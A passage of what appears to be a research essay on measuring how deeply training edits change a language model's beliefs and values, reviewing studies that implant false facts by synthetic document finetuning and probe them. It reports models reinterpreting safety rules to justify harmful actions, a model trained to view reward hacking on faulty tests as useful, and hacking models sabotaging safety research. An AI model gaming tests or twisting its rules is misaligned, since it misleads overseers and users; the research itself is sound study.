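A model can also cite its safety rules but reinterpret them to justify a harmful action. Li and colleagues measured this "policy misuse" in models trained on three sets of principles built on the same five rules. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20% with the rules alone, 12% when the researchers added more detailed subrules, and 2% when they explained the values behind the rules. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

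These figures come from a qualitative reading of the models' reasoning, but they are the closest any of these studies comes to checking whether a cited rule supports the choice. Counting cited principles would not distinguish a model that follows its rule from one that twists it, because both cite the rule equally often. The figures also suggest training an edited model on why the worse-off person should come first, as well as on the rule itself.

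## What do scattered reasons show about how deep an edit goes?

Suppose the retrained model picks the worse-off person in nearly all of 300 dilemmas, but its justifications cite Ruth's sleepless nights, Ines's unheated car and dozens of other details. A developer might conclude that the edit is shallow, so that the model has learned to give certain answers without acquiring anything more general. The argument has three premises:

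1. A deep edit gives the model a general disposition, such as a tendency to put the worse-off person first.
2. A general disposition shows in the model's reasons, so the same principle recurs across dilemmas.
3. The extraction method reads those reasons correctly.

Scattered reasons would prove that the edit was shallow if all three always held, but each has exceptions. The argument also needs an account of depth that doesn't depend on the reasons a model gives, because otherwise "shallow" would just mean "scattered".

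### An independent measure of depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide such an account for facts in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measure whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it (generality), whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model's internal representation of the fact resembles that of a true statement.

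The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts fell into four groups by plausibility. Some were events too recent for the model to know about, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were plausible events from before that date, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane), or egregious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

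The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which adjusts selected weights to link a subject with a new object, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other documents consistent with the false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

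| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except for egregious facts | Poor | Resembles true statements on a standard test |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| SDF | Good, but weaker for egregious facts | Good, but weaker for egregious facts | Resembles true statements on a standard test; only the most plausible facts pass a stricter one |

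To test generality, the researchers asked a model given the false cake fact to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they told models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticise text containing the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference to the results for SDF. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, the model switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

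The standard test of internal representation used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. In the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe specifically to find the false ones. After synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the probe still missed all the false events set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five plausible ones set before it.

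The three measures can give different results for the same edit. Facts inserted by prompting were general, but models abandoned them under pressure. One SDF model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Anyone who calls an edit shallow therefore needs to say in which respect. Scattered reasons are most directly evidence about generality, because explaining a choice is another task that the edit could affect.

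### What if the labels had no common principle?

Narrow training can give a model a general disposition. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one belief about the self, for example that one is incapable. They then asked other kinds of question, such as why something had happened or how to cope with it. Each question had six possible replies, each expressing a different belief, and they recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability.

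The share of replies expressing the trained belief rose from an average of 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that carried part of the effect. They estimated it using only the kind of question covered in training. When they added it to untrained models, the largest shifts on the other kinds of question were 30–60% as large as those from training. This supports the idea that a common internal source can produce similar changes in quite different answers.

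But those reactions all came from one belief, while the labels in a preference edit may have no common source, as with the simulated citizen assembly's votes. A model could learn those votes thoroughly without acquiring a single principle, because there may have been none behind them. Its scattered reasons would then describe the edit accurately. Mixed sources also weakened the effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment. When they replaced some of the reactions, the shift was 6.2 percentage points less specific to the target belief if the replacements expressed another belief than if they were neutral.

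A defender of the argument could reply that the edited model must have learned something the votes had in common if it also picks the worse-off person in dilemmas about flood relief, which resemble nothing in its training data. Unrelated votes would give it nothing to apply to a new topic. This is a good reply, but the model might have learned several principles and give some weight to each, as Ross would. For an edit based on votes, scattered reasons are evidence against a single new principle, but only weak evidence that the edit is shallow. The objection doesn't arise if the developer generated all the labels from one rule.

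### What if the model explains itself as it did before?

A model could learn a rule from an edit and still explain its choices the way it did before, especially if the edit trained only one-letter answers. If the original model tended to mention concrete details of people's lives, the edited one may keep mentioning Ruth's sleepless nights, even though it now picks her because of a general rule about need.

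What a model has learned can appear in one kind of answer and not in another. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), SDF models reliably stated an implanted belief when asked directly, but often failed to use it in other tasks. To help the models use the belief more readily, the researchers removed the special prefix on each document and the ordinary web text, which the usual recipe includes to stop models from bringing up the implanted fact too often. The format of the training data can therefore affect where a belief appears, as well as whether the model acquires it.

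A disposition can affect every kind of answer and still leave the answers looking varied. In Wu and colleagues' models, the trained belief accounted for about half of the replies that shared its positive or negative tone. Suppose it gets 36% of all replies, the two other beliefs with the same tone get 18% each, and the three with the opposite tone share the remaining 28% equally. The effective number of beliefs is then about 5.2 out of 6. A researcher who looked only at that number would see almost no convergence, although the trained belief's share has more than doubled.

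Scattered reasons suggest that an edit is not fully general, because it hasn't reached the model's explanations. Models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) used the implanted facts even when writing code or planning a task, which looked very different from the training documents. A deep preference edit should likewise affect how the model explains its choices, unless the model judges case by case, as a particularist would recommend.

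That answer is less convincing for edits trained only on one-letter answers. Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the training documents while keeping their number at 40,000. Greater diversity made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirectly related tasks. One-letter answers are about as uniform as training data can be, so they could plausibly leave the model's explanations unchanged. Scattered reasons would then show a real limit to the edit's generality, but not that the model would abandon the rule in a debate or that it has no internal representation of the rule.

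### What if the method creates the scatter?

The researcher may also have grouped the reasons too finely, which would make one rule about the worse-off look like several. Labelling errors have a similar effect. Suppose the model cites need in every justification, but the LLM judge mislabels 20% of them and spreads its errors evenly over ten other principles. The measured effective number of principles would then be 2.6 instead of 1.

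Slocum and colleagues had a comparable problem with their stricter probe. They found that it responded to features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also to features for how normal or unsurprising something was. The synthetic documents used words that express surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have partly picked up their style. The researchers warn that a difference between implanted and true facts doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted ones. Similarly, a method that separates justifications by their wording can find differences unrelated to principles.

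This objection is easier to answer than the others because researchers can test it on justifications they already have. If they use the same judge and grouping before and after the edit, a fall in the effective number from 9 to 4 is informative even if both figures are too high. The comparison is less reliable if the edit also changes the style of the justifications. For example, the judge may make more errors on shorter ones. If the reasons remain scattered even when every appeal to need counts as one principle, fine grouping doesn't explain the scatter.

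### Can a repeated principle be just as shallow?

Suppose instead that the model cites need in 290 of its 300 justifications. This doesn't prove that the edit is deep, because training on a narrow subject can make a model bring it up everywhere. Slocum and colleagues saw this with a simpler version of SDF. After they implanted a false account of how regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model brought up the drug in an example answer about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Models were also about equally likely to mention the implanted subject when asked what true information they had recently learned as when asked what false information they had learned, so the subject was prominent whether or not they treated it as true.

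A preference edit could make need prominent in the same way. One way to check is to include dilemmas that need can't settle, such as a choice between two patients who are equally badly off, one of whom has been promised the treatment. If the model still cites need as its reason, it is probably repeating a phrase.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that even a general shift in a model's replies may not depend much on the case in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, replies that expressed the trained belief gained more than 20 percentage points, but some of them may have become more probable after any prompt. Once the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt, the gain fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. This would be a serious weakness in a moral principle, which the model has to apply to the facts of each case.

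Training a model on a value can also change its language in ways that have little to do with that value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), models trained on different values all expressed more empathy and validation. If an edited model's justifications express much more sympathy for people in pain, the cause might be value training in general rather than a new rule about need.

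The model may also be role-playing. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Collecting hundreds of justifications with the same friendly question would not reveal this difference, or whether a model is reciting a memorised principle, as in the work on Claude's constitution. High scores on simple questions have the same limitation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training on ten thousand facts raised the belief rate for new ones from 0.09 to 0.86, but the researchers caution that high rates may not reflect how deep the belief is.

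### From facts to values

The three tests of depth apply fairly easily to preferences. To test generality, a researcher could ask the edited model, without mentioning need, to draft rules for a hospital waiting list and see whether the draft puts the worse-off first. To test robustness, the researcher could tell the model that its training contained a mistake, or have another model argue for maximizing total benefit. To test internal representation, the researcher could check whether a direction estimated from medical dilemmas also changes answers about housing.

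But the results would be harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues could train their probes on statements that everyone agrees are true or false, and there is no comparable list of moral principles. Resistance to argument is also a less reliable sign of a firmly held view. A model that gives up on 450°F after four rounds of debate did not hold the belief firmly, but a model may be reasoning well if it makes an exception to a rule about need after learning that another patient would gain a hundred times as much.

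Values also compete in a way that facts don't. A model edited to treat 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes should use it in every ordinary cake recipe, but one edited to give weight to need may still cite a promise in the next dilemma, because the promise may outweigh need there. Varied reasons are therefore weaker evidence that a value edit is shallow than varied answers are that a factual edit is shallow.

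Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test normative beliefs (beliefs about what is right or acceptable). In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested one about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of solving the task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. On versions of the generality and robustness tests from *Believe It or Not*, the trained model expressed this belief far more often than the original model did, even in debates.

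Next, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests to teach the model to hack. Earlier research had found that models that learn this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable prevented most of this spread, but the documents did not. On an average of ten measures of misbehaviour, training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while hacking models that had neither the documents nor the instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the model had fully absorbed the idea that hacking was harmless, learning to hack should have made it misbehave less than those models.

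Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can create new associations more easily than it can override old ones. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, a link the original model didn't have. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents gave significantly more consequentialist reasons in a test based on Samway and colleagues' dilemmas. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Training on code can therefore change the reasons a model gives in moral dilemmas if earlier training has linked reward hacking to those reasons.

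The evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems. The documents also increased misbehaviour on one of the measures before the model had learned to hack, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to break. Still, the experiment gives a concrete reason to doubt that an edit goes deep just because the model consistently cites one principle. An edited model might cite need in every dilemma and defend it in every debate while its older priorities still determine what it learns from later training.

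### How far should scattered reasons change a developer's mind?

An invented example shows how strong the evidence might be. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that an edit is shallow or deep, and that scattered reasons appear in 80% of shallow edits and 40% of deep ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an edit with scattered reasons is shallow is

$$P(\text{shallow}\mid\text{scattered})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}\approx0.67$$

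The evidence raises the probability that the edit was shallow from 50% to 67%, which might justify more tests but not a confident conclusion. A developer who started at 20% would end at 33% and still think the edit was probably deep.

Even fairly reliable premises could produce the 40% rate of scattered reasons among deep edits. Suppose each of the three premises holds for 85% of deep edits, independently of the others, so that all three hold for about 61%. If reasons look scattered whenever any premise fails, the other 39% of deep edits will have scattered reasons.

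The objections change the result by changing these rates. All the rows in the table start from even odds.

| Situation | Scattered if shallow | Scattered if deep | Probability of shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Labels come from many voters with different principles | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Labels come from one rule, and training includes reasons | 80% | 10% | 89% |
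| Shallow edits often teach a fixed phrase | 50% | 40% | 56% |

Testing control models trained on a known principle could replace some of the invented rates with measured ones. Until someone measures those rates, the same scattered reasons could be anything from strong evidence to almost none, depending on the edit.

Convergence, by contrast, raises the probability of a deep edit to 75% in the original example, where it appears in 20% of shallow edits and 60% of deep ones. If fixed phrases cause convergence in half of all shallow edits, that probability falls to 55%.

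Collecting more justifications of the same kind helps less than it might seem to. Ten batches of scattered reasons would raise the probability of a shallow edit to 99.9% if each batch were independent evidence, but the model's old habits of explanation could be causing the scatter in all of them. A different kind of test, such as a debate, is more useful. Suppose the model abandons the edited preference in a debate after 70% of shallow edits and 25% of deep ones, and that among edits of the same depth, this result is unrelated to whether the reasons are scattered. If a model gives scattered reasons and also abandons the preference, the edit then has about an 85% chance of being shallow.
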